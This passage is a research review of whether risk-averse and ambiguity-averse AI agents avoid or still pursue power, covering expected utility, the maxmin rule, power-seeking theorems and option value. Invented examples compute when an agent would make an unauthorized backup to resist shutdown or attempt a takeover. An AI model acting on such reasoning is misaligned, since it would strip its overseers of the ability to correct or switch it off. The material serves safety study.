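# Whether robustness-seeking agents are safer or still converge on power and options

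## Robust decision rules, power and the question between them

A decision rule is a method for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. The standard rule in economics and much of artificial intelligence is expected-utility maximization. An agent following it scores how good each possible outcome of an action would be, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have also studied rules that protect an agent against bad luck, irrecoverable losses, or having the wrong probabilities. A robust agent is one that follows any such protective rule.

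One of the oldest worries in AI safety is that a capable AI system, with almost any goal, would find it useful to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. People usually picture this system as a plain maximizer that will risk everything for a large enough prize. A cautious agent might refuse that gamble, but it might still want spare resources, open options and protection against shutdown as insurance.

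### Expected utility, risk aversion and ruin

Suppose an action leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Write u for the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome its number. The action's expected utility is then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the usual reason for expecting advanced AI systems to follow this rule. A theorem that began with John von Neumann's work in the 1940s implies that an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not behave as if it maximized some expected utility. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can therefore drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. He thinks a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for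 such weaknesses and remove them.

The theorem leaves open the shape of u, which determines an agent's attitude to risk. When outcomes are amounts of a resource, such as money or computing time, a risk-neutral agent ranks gambles by the expected amount, so its utility rises in a straight line. An agent that is risk-averse in resources prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount, because each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training this trait into AI systems, gives the example of an AI that chooses a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount would take the $40, because its utility is about 6.3 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. Both agents maximize expected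 utility, but with different utility curves. The two curves that matter most in what follows are constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which utility stays below a fixed ceiling however much wealth the agent has, and log utility, which underlies the Kelly rule for sizing repeated bets.

Ruin is an outcome from which the agent cannot recover, such as losing everything or permanent shutdown. Unlike an ordinary loss, it ends the agent's sequence of choices. An agent that runs a 10% risk of ruin every year has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, however well it does in the years it survives. An agent with plans for the tenth year therefore has a reason to use some of its resources to lower that risk now, even if it is risk-neutral.

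### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

So far the agent has known its probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour wins $100. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way.

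Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, in which the agent does not know the probabilities because its information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice forbid the pattern, but when Ellsberg last asked him, Savage was among those who still wanted to keep choosing that way after reflection. Ellsberg's examples of ambiguity outside the urn included the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. An AI system guessing how its overseers would react to it would presumably be in a similar position.

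The economists Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, work through the urn with a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989. The agent keeps a credal set C, the set of all probability distributions it treats as possible. The maxmin rule values each action by its expected utility under the worst distribution in that set and picks the action with the highest such value:

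V(a) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of a under p

Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let C contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3. A bet on black is worth 0, because the worst distribution has no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every distribution, while "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because the worst distribution has no yellow balls. The agent therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are the choices Ellsberg described.

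The maxmin agent judges each bet by its average payoff under the worst distribution, not by its worst payoff. Every one of these bets can pay nothing, so, as Ellsberg pointed out, someone who compared only the worst payoffs would be indifferent between them. An agent using minimax regret picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best action in hindsight is smallest. Ellsberg noted that this rule does not produce the urn choices either.

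The maxmin rule can also make a combination of bets worth more than either bet alone, which matters for questions about power. A bet on yellow, like a bet on black, is worth 0 to the agent. But if a fair coin decides which of the two colours the bet is on, the chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the mix of balls. The agent therefore values the combined bet as highly as a bet on red. Machina and Siniscalchi describe this as a preference for hedging, meaning a preference for arrangements whose value does not depend on facts the agent cannot determine.

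Unlike a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer, a maxmin agent breaks the axioms behind Omohundro's argument. He thinks a self-improving machine would tend to conclude that it should abandon the maxmin rule. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) is more doubtful about the pressure toward coherence. An agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept some combination of bets that guarantees a loss, but it loses little if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or has a general policy against betting. Bostrom was writing about incoherent beliefs, not the maxmin rule, but his point seems to apply to the rule too.

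### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described such tendencies as "drives" that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It can't play chess after it is shut down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. More computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, and a utility function that is only about chess doesn't penalize taking them from someone else.

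*Rational agents have universal drives*, a later essay by Omohundro (2013), describes self-protection in more detail. The essay's chess-playing robot would harden itself physically, store its data redundantly in several locations with error detection, and make copies of itself so that the loss of any one copy "becomes less catastrophic". Omohundro derives these insurance-like precautions for a robot that maximizes expected chess wins and has no dislike of risk as such.

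Bostrom makes a more guarded claim. He calls an instrumental value convergent if securing it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Self-preservation qualifies because most goals extend into the future, and an agent that is still running can help achieve them. Resources qualify because, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

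Bostrom also names conditions under which the argument weakens. An agent that cannot expand easily may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort, and one that arrives after its competitors may find none left to take. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review further objections. An agent whose goal is to do nothing has little use for resources. An agent may also have reason to pursue some of the subgoals but not others. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could lose control over the goals of its improved successor, a reason for restraint that would apply to a cautious agent. Ben Goertzel objects that safety depends on the goals real systems have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Other researchers have tried to prove versions of the claim as theorems about power, meaning the ability to achieve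 many different goals.

### Two hypotheses about caution

*Risk-Averse AIs* gives the clearest current argument for one hypothesis, that caution removes the extreme behaviour. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might give itself a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of those resources to make cooperation the better deal. If it is risk-averse enough, a modest offer will do, because most of its possible utility comes from the first small share. The argument holds only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive what it was offered for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, so it does not apply to an AI that is almost certain of winning.

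The rival hypothesis is that robustness-seeking agents would hedge by acquiring resources, keeping options open and protecting their own survival. Bostrom supplies most of the argument for it. He imagines a superintelligence with no serious rivals that cares only about one small region of space. It could still harvest resources from far outside that region to build ever stronger defences around it. Because further resources would keep getting easier to acquire, it might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. In his similar example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, count them repeatedly and acquire more resources for further checks, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about and no other action had higher expected utility.

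Diminishing returns have opposite effects in the two arguments. They make a risky grab for the universe unattractive to an agent that can have enough without it, but they do very little to stop an agent that already has enough from using its surplus to protect what it has, when it loses little by doing so and the remaining danger never quite reaches zero. So the two hypotheses don't strictly contradict each other. The same agent could turn down a coin flip for world domination and still put a copy of itself somewhere its overseers cannot reach.

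"Safer" can therefore mean three different things. The agent may take fewer reckless gambles, so that it does not attempt a takeover (seizing control from people against their will) when success is unlikely. It may accumulate less money, computing power or influence. Or it may resist shutdown less, so that people who want to switch it off still can. An agent can be safer in one sense but not another, since one that refuses every gamble may still accumulate reserves, and one that owns almost nothing may still hide backups. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI with too much risk aversion becomes even less inclined to rebel, but more inclined to steal a tiny sum it is almost certain to get than to cooperate for a larger payment it is less sure of receiving.

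### The three-option case

This invented example compares the rules on the same numbers. It is not evidence about real systems. An agent holds 100 units of resources, and shutdown would leave it with 1. It has three options.

Comply means accepting oversight. The agent keeps its 100 units but faces a 10% chance of shutdown. Insure means making an unauthorized backup, which uses 5 of its units and cuts the chance of shutdown to 1%. Seize means trying to take resources by force, with a 50% chance of ending up with 1,000 units; a failed attempt leads to shutdown.

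| Option | Units if it keeps running | Chance of shutdown | Units after shutdown | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | 10% | 1 | 90.1 |
| Insure | 95 | 1% | 1 | 94.06 |
| Seize | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 500.5 |

A risk-neutral agent looks only at the last column, where Seize leads by a wide margin, so it chooses Seize. It would still choose Seize if the chance of success were only 10%, since the expected amount would then be 100.9.

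If Seize is unavailable, the risk-neutral agent chooses Insure. It would give up as many as 9 units for the backup, because lowering the risk of losing nearly everything by nine percentage points is worth about that much on average. So in this case an agent can resist shutdown without being risk-averse. Accumulation and resistance have to be treated separately, because an agent that chooses Insure ends up with less than under Comply if nothing goes wrong, yet is much harder to switch off.

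A different rule can give a different answer. If utility flattens out quickly enough, 1,000 units are hardly better than 100, and the 50% chance of shutdown matters most. The table alone doesn't determine what a maxmin agent would choose, because that depends on how far it thinks the 10%, 1% and 50% probabilities could be wrong. An agent that looked only at worst outcomes could not rank the options, because each can end with 1 unit.

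The agent's choice also depends on the score for shutdown, even if the decision rule stays the same. Suppose the agent still maximizes its expected score, and its score equals its units as long as it keeps running, but shutdown scores something other than 1. If shutdown scores above 45, Comply beats Insure because the units used for the backup now outweigh its benefit, though Seize still beats both. If shutdown scores below about −828, the agent chooses Insure over Seize.

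## What power-seeking theorems say about robust agents

The three-option case assumes a single goal, under which more units are always better. A proof of instrumental convergence must cover many possible goals and show what most of them favour. Most existing proofs build on the model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), in which agents are perfect maximizers. A follow-up paper extended the results to several other decision rules, but not to maxmin.

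### Power as average optimal value

The model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. The agent multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can get starting from state s.

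Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging optimal value over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts a discounted total into something like a reward per step, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

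Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state (one it can never leave) has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Its power is lower, about 0.58 with γ close to 1, if it has to return to the first state after every step in the second.

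These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If it includes only goals that shutdown satisfies perfectly, the shutdown state has the most power. So a general theorem can't rest on one choice of distribution.

### Counting goals by permutation

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain their method with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. A maximizer whose goal gives death a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0 goes left. If the utilities of death and the cherry are swapped, it goes right for the cherry. If those of death and the apple are swapped instead, it goes right for the apple. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, four make survival the best choice. The same count holds for any three different numbers,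 because these swaps turn each goal that favours death into two goals that favour survival.

Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for Markov decision processes. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the same structure but relabelled states. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action with more futures as favour the other. The result holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

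Their result on terminal states needs much less symmetry. It concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. If such an agent could stay forever in more than one state, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. The agent might still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room. But it can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether. This depends on the long horizon, because with γ = 0 and independent, identically distributed rewards, the agent looks only at the next state and has no reason to prefer the action that leaves more options open later.

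The theorems apply most directly to resistance to shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also show that an action can lead to more power even though it is usually not the best action. In one of their environments, going north gives access to three end states and going north-east to only two of them, so north leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3). But north is a longer route to the two shared end states, so north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

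Turner and Tadepalli proved that a larger set of options produces a stronger tendency to seek power, a question the 2019 paper had left open. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many permutations of a reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. So an action that leads to 500 times as many options as another is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

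### Which decision rules the theorems cover

The counting argument requires only that the agent's choice changes in the right way when outcomes swap utilities, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, for every utility function that makes the agent favour A, there are n ways of swapping utilities that make it favour B. The swapped functions must also belong to the set under consideration, and no two swaps may produce the same function. Then utility functions that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. A rule that always picks death, whatever the utilities, isn't retargetable.

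Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for seven rules:

| Rule | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Takes an option with the highest expected utility |
| Random optimal choice | Picks at random among the options tied for highest |
| Anti-rational choice | Takes an option with the lowest expected utility |
| Boltzmann choice | Picks at random, with better options exponentially more likely |
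| Best of k | Draws k options at random and takes the best of them |
| Satisficing | Picks at random among options that meet a threshold |
| Quantilizing | Picks at random from a top fraction of the options |

The tendency can be much weaker under some of these rules. In the Pac-Man example, the maximizer favours survival under four of the six goals. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is more likely to survive than die under only two, and is equally likely to do either under the other four.

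The theorems still apply to agents that are risk-averse about resources, because these agents maximize expected utility with a curved utility function and so fall under the first rule. When every outcome is certain, the curve doesn't change which one the agent prefers most. For example, the outcome with the highest utility u still ranks highest after the CARA formula replaces each u with 1 − e^(−αu).

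The maxmin rule is not on the list. It differs from anti-rational choice, which may look similar, because a maxmin agent tries to guard against the worst outcome while an anti-rational agent seeks it out. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a broader theorem about any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities. This theorem doesn't cover the maxmin rule either, because a maxmin agent with several distributions in its credal set has several expected utilities for each option.

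Some maxmin agents would still satisfy the general definition of retargetability. For example, an agent might face four doors, one on the left and three on the right. Each door leads to one of two end states that no other door leads to, and the agent doesn't know the odds. A maxmin agent scores each door by the worse of its two end states and picks the highest-scoring door. Whenever the left door wins, swapping its pair of utilities with the pair behind any door on the right makes that door win instead. So goals that favour the right outnumber the others by at least three to one, as they would for a maximizer. Agents can therefore still tend to favour having more options under ambiguity, when the agent does the choosing and every option is ambiguous in the same way.

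The theorems require swapped goals to be among those under consideration, which limits what they imply about the three-option case. In that case, outcomes are amounts of one resource, and the agent always prefers more. Swapping the utilities of 1 unit and 1,000 units would produce an agent that prefers less, which the case rules out. The counting argument therefore can't rank Comply, Insure and Seize, and their ranking depends on the shape of the utility curve.

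### When someone else chooses

In the four-door example, the agent controls which door it goes through. In a second, invented example, it may lose control of the choice. The agent can go to a single terminal state or to a hub that leads to three others. The utilities of all four terminal states are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

If the agent chooses at the hub, the hub is worth as much as the best of its three end states. The terminal state is worth more only if it is the best of all four, which has probability 1/4, so the hub is worth more with probability 3/4. If an adversary chooses at the hub instead, and the environment is otherwise the same, the hub is worth as much as the worst of its three end states. It is then worth more than the terminal state only if the terminal state is the worst of all four, which has probability 1/4.

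Now suppose that the agent chooses at the hub, but with probability ε the adversary overrides it. Let M be the utility of the best end state at the hub and m that of the worst. The hub is worth

(1 − ε)M + εm

At ε = 1/2, the hub's value is the midpoint between the utilities of its best and worst end states. If the utility distribution is symmetric, this midpoint is as likely to lie above the terminal state's utility as below it, so the agent prefers the hub half the time. It prefers the hub more often when ε is smaller and less often when ε is larger. For utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that it prefers the hub is 3/4 − ε/2. If the hub has more end states, the turning point stays at ε = 1/2, but the probability changes more steeply with ε.

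| Probability of an override (ε) | Hub with 3 end states wins | Hub with 99 end states wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 20% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 35% | 21% |
| 100% | 25% | 1% |

Adding options makes the hub more attractive when the agent will probably choose among them, and less attractive when the adversary probably will. The point where the preference flips changes if the distribution isn't symmetric. It is at an ε of about 0.70 when a few end states are far better than the rest, as in an exponential distribution, and about 0.30 in the mirror image of that distribution, where a few end states are disastrous.

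This happens only if the override is hostile. If whoever takes over picks an end state at random, the probability that the hub is the better choice is 3/4 − ε/4 for evenly spread utilities, and it never drops below one half. An expected-utility maximizer that treats interference as random would therefore usually keep going to the hub. A maxmin agent that knows nothing about how the other party would choose must value the hub as if the choice were hostile, even if the other party means no harm.

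Doubt about ε has a similar effect. An expected-utility maximizer that estimates a 20% probability of a hostile override prefers the hub in 65% of cases. A maxmin agent that can't rule out any probability between 0 and 60% assumes the worst case, 60%, and prefers the hub in only 45% of cases.

So a worst-case agent favors options that it controls and is averse to outcomes that it doesn't. It could stay away from situations in which others might decide, which would make it look modest, or it could stay and spend resources on lowering ε. The example doesn't settle whether the agent would accept being switched off, because the terminal state is treated as one more random draw. An agent that scores shutdown as the worst possible outcome would not accept it.

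### How much the theorems predict

In the abstract of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with human ones. Turner and colleagues had been more careful. They caution that real systems rarely learn optimal policies, that real tasks often hide part of the state from the agent, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They also note that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, although developers try to choose good reward functions and will pick some far more often than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

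Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed trained agents in 2023 with a further theorem that builds on the same model. Turner and Tadepalli had already argued that training itself is retargetable once it works well enough. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward based on the items it collects can steer it to another room. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can be steered to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable and therefore to produce stronger power-seeking tendencies, though they label the step to real-world agents as speculation.

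The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the theorems depend too heavily on the details of reinforcement learning, such as rewards that add up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he instead uses decision trees in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events and only the final outcome has a utility. He models ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function, under which every way of shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes is equally likely. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree on several definitions of power.

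Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we often can't tell which of two options would give it more power, so convergence doesn't help us predict its choice. The hub example has a similar problem, although Tarsney's trees contain chance events and no adversaries. At ε = 0.6, the hub wins 45% of the time if utilities are evenly spread, but about 55% under the exponential distribution. Which option most goals favour therefore depends on the distribution, even though both distributions treat the four end states alike.

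According to Tarsney, convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could achieve almost any goal. An adversary would also have very little left to decide, so an agent that plans for the worst case would have less reason to avoid such power. The attempt to gain it could still deter the agent, because other people can interfere until it succeeds.

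Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so his proofs don't extend to maxmin agents. He also doubts the usual justification for that assumption, which resembles Omohundro's argument from sure losses. If he is right, we have less reason to expect advanced systems to abandon the maxmin rule, so it matters more that the theorems don't cover it.

Other philosophers question whether power is a convergent goal. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) argues that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them. Tarsney replies that Gallow mainly finds too little support for the claim that power-seeking is convergent, and does not show that the claim is false. Tarsney sees his own proofs as supplying part of the missing support.

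David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorems don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, even if power were useful for nearly every goal. Thorstad splits Bostrom's definition of convergence into "Goal Realization" (power would help with many goals) and "Goal Pursuit" (many agents would probably pursue it). He says the argument for existential risk needs a stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which is that agents would pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

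A defender could answer that AI systems may lack Thorstad's scruples. Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build systems with somewhat wrong goals and may fail to notice. But a system that slightly overvalues green tea is no threat to humanity. For disempowerment to follow, he argues, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. He calls the second possibility "rapid swamping". The shape of a robust agent's utility function could help here. If the agent's utility from resources has a ceiling, and disempowering people would lower its utility by more than it could still gain before reaching that ceiling, no quantity of resources will make up for the loss. A ceiling doesn't provide this protection if the agent doesn't care about people.

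Thorstad's evidence that advanced systems won't go so badly wrong is weaker than the distinctions he draws. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. Turner's thesis already contains a reply to this kind of argument, which is that an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. A model's answers about a hypothetical case are good evidence that it knows what people want, but much weaker evidence that it is motivated to do it.

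Defenders can also drop the claim that takeover is likely and make a more modest one. Tarsney suggests that if agents tend to seek power by default, and aligning them is hard, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict what any particular system will do. He isn't sure how hard alignment will be, so he doesn't endorse the full argument for catastrophe.

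For robust agents, a lot depends on how much power the agent would need. Thorstad's objection is strongest against Seize, which requires an agent willing to harm people on a large scale. Insure requires only that the agent care a little more about continuing to run than about staying within its authorization, so an agent with most of the scruples Thorstad describes could still make the unauthorized backup.

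## The value of open options under risk and ambiguity

An agent might want to keep running so that it can make choices later, even if it has no particular plan yet. Economists have worked out how much keeping choices open is worth, and how attitudes to risk and ambiguity change that value.

### Menus and flexibility

Call the set of actions that an agent can choose from later its menu. Suppose the agent first receives a signal s with probability p(s), and then takes the action in menu M with the highest expected utility given that signal. The menu is now worth

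V(M) = the sum, over all signals s, of p(s) × the highest expected utility of any action in M given s

Adding an action to the menu M can't lower the highest expected utility after any signal, because the agent can ignore the addition, so V(M) can't fall. This holds whatever the shape of the utility function, including for risk-neutral, CARA and logarithmic agents. It also holds for a maxmin agent that can count on itself to carry out its plan, since every plan available with the smaller menu is still available with the larger one.

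The argument assumes that keeping options open requires no sacrifice and that the agent itself chooses among them. In the hub example, extra end states could hurt the agent if a hostile party overrode its choice. The argument also assumes that other people don't react to which options the agent has. A negotiator who is known to be able to back down may get a worse deal than one who can't. Finally, it assumes that the agent will choose later by the preferences it has now, which some ambiguity-averse agents don't do.

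An agent that knows what it will want gains nothing from a larger menu if the smaller one already contains its favourite item. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that never rank a menu below any of its subsets, but may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Under one further condition, such an agent behaves as if it were unsure of its future tastes and expected to pick its favourite item once it knew them. For example, suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and an umbrella or a pair of sunglasses is worth 1 in the right weather and 0 otherwise. Either item alone has an expected value of 1/2, but a menu with both is worth 1 if the agent can choose after learning the weather.

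Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) developed this interpretation further. Under it, an agent can value flexibility without being able to list the events that might make it useful.

### Irreversible choices and learning

Keeping options open matters most when an action would permanently close them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more has a stronger case for delay than one who ignores that prospect. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preserving the land "quasi-option value".

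In an invented example, a planner can develop some land now, or leave it and decide again next year. Developing now brings a net gain of 2 this year. After that, development brings either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, with equal probability, and the planner will know which before next year's decision.

| Plan | Total if development turns out well | Total if it turns out badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
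| Develop now | 12 | −6 | 3 |
| Wait, then develop regardless | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait, then develop only if the news is good | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Developing now is worth 3. Waiting is worth 1 to a planner who ignores the coming news and 5 to one who takes it into account, so the first develops now and the second waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, which is 4. Hanemann (1989) pointed out in *Information and the concept of option value* that this differs from the overall value of the information, which is only 2 here because the information raises the best achievable total from 3 to 5.

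Quasi-option value comes from being able to act on news, so it exists even for this risk-neutral planner. Economists had earlier traced a different kind of option value to risk aversion. If no news were coming, the planner would develop now. If development were reversible at no cost, the planner would also develop now and undo it after bad news, for an expected total of 7.

The value of waiting also depends on where information comes from. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. If developing a small part were the only way to learn, waiting would teach the planner nothing. The case for holding back is also less general when the planner can choose how much to develop instead of all or nothing. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it survives if information becomes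 more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails if the planner is very reluctant to shift benefits between periods.

Quasi-option value can also change the three-option case. Suppose the agent will learn, after a waiting period, whether Seize would succeed. The chances of shutdown under Comply and Insure apply to that period, and the agent faces no other risk if it then decides against Seize. A risk-neutral agent compares these plans:

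| Plan | Expected units |
|---|---|
| Seize at once | 500.5 |
| Comply while waiting, then Seize only if it would succeed | 495.1 |
| Insure while waiting, then Seize only if it would succeed | 542.0 |

The agent makes the unauthorized backup first, because a shutdown during the wait would prevent it from using what it learns. It would never attempt a takeover that failed, so it would take fewer reckless gambles than an agent that tried to seize control immediately. But it would resist shutdown while it waited, and it would still take over in half of cases.

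### What risk and ambiguity change

Risk aversion can make waiting more or less attractive, depending on which choice is risky. In the land example, a CARA agent with α = 0.1 values waiting for news as much as a sure gain of about 3.8. If no news were coming, it would leave the land alone and get 0, so its quasi-option value is also about 3.8, slightly less than the risk-neutral planner's 4. But it values developing now at about −0.6, so it prefers waiting by about 4.4, compared with 2 for the risk-neutral planner.

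If someone offers a sure payment of 4 for giving up the land permanently, the risk-neutral planner refuses because waiting is worth 5, but the CARA agent accepts. Risk aversion favours keeping options open when committing is a gamble, and giving them up when committing brings a sure reward. *Risk-Averse AIs* relies on the second effect when it proposes paying AI systems to cooperate.

Let p be the lowest probability of good news that a maxmin planner considers possible. Developing now is worth 18p − 6 to this planner, and waiting is worth 10p. A planner certain that the probability is 80% develops now, since 8.4 is more than 8. A maxmin planner who considers every probability from 60% to 100% possible waits, since 4.8 is less than 6. Ambiguity lowers both values, but it lowers the value of developing more, because a planner who waits can still avoid the loss.

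Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, prove this for a firm deciding when to build a factory for a patented product. The firm is risk-neutral but uses the maxmin rule. More ambiguity lowers the value of the patent, while more risk (a wider spread of profits with the same average) raises it. In the land example, spreading the later results to a gain of 14 or a loss of 12 would raise the value of waiting to 7 and leave the value of developing now at 3. More ambiguity and more risk both make the firm more likely to wait, but for different reasons.

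In other models, ambiguity instead leads investors to act sooner. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, describe an investor who can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of two periods, and the investor values a payoff one period away at a fifth of its size. If a rise has probability 1/2, the right to invest is worth 0.8, and the investor invests only after two rises. If the investor uses the maxmin rule and thinks the probability could be either 1/2 or 1/4, the right is worth 0.25, and the investor invests after one rise, because a sure profit of 5 now beats a worst-case value of 4 from waiting.

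Miao and Wang attribute the conflict to what the agent faces after committing. If committing ends the uncertainty, ambiguity reduces only the value of waiting, so the agent commits sooner. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) gives the same explanation for its finding that ambiguity speeds up the decision. In the examples in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024), stronger ambiguity aversion also leads to earlier exits. If the rewards of committing are themselves ambiguous, as with the profits from Nishimura and Ozaki's factory, the agent may commit later. Similarly, doubt about future profits leads a firm to close sooner, while doubt about what it could do after closing leads it to stay open longer.

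By the same logic, an ambiguity-averse AI system should be quicker to accept a guaranteed payment that settles its future, but slower to hand control to overseers whose reactions it can't predict or to attempt an irreversible takeover with unknown odds. An agent that is ambiguity-averse in general could therefore keep some options and give up others early.

Extreme ambiguity weakens the motive for keeping options open. In Miao and Wang's investment model, an investor completely ignorant of the odds places no value on waiting and invests whenever the worst-case return covers the cost. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) notes that most such models assume agents consider only the worst case. It analyses agents who also give some weight to the best case, and who would presumably still have some reason to wait.

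### When an agent pays to remove an option

The argument that a larger menu can't hurt fails for an agent that expects to abandon its present plan. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives an example using a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green. Before one ball is drawn, a maxmin agent that is risk-neutral about the prize must choose between a safe action and a bet.

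The safe action pays 1 if the ball is green and 1/2 otherwise. The bet also pays 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the agent learns only that fact and must then guess amber or blue, winning 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Before the draw, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Worst mix of balls | Expected payoff under that mix |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe action | No green balls | 1/2 |
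| Bet, then guess amber | No green balls | 1/3 |
| Bet, then guess blue | Every mix is equally good | 2/3 |

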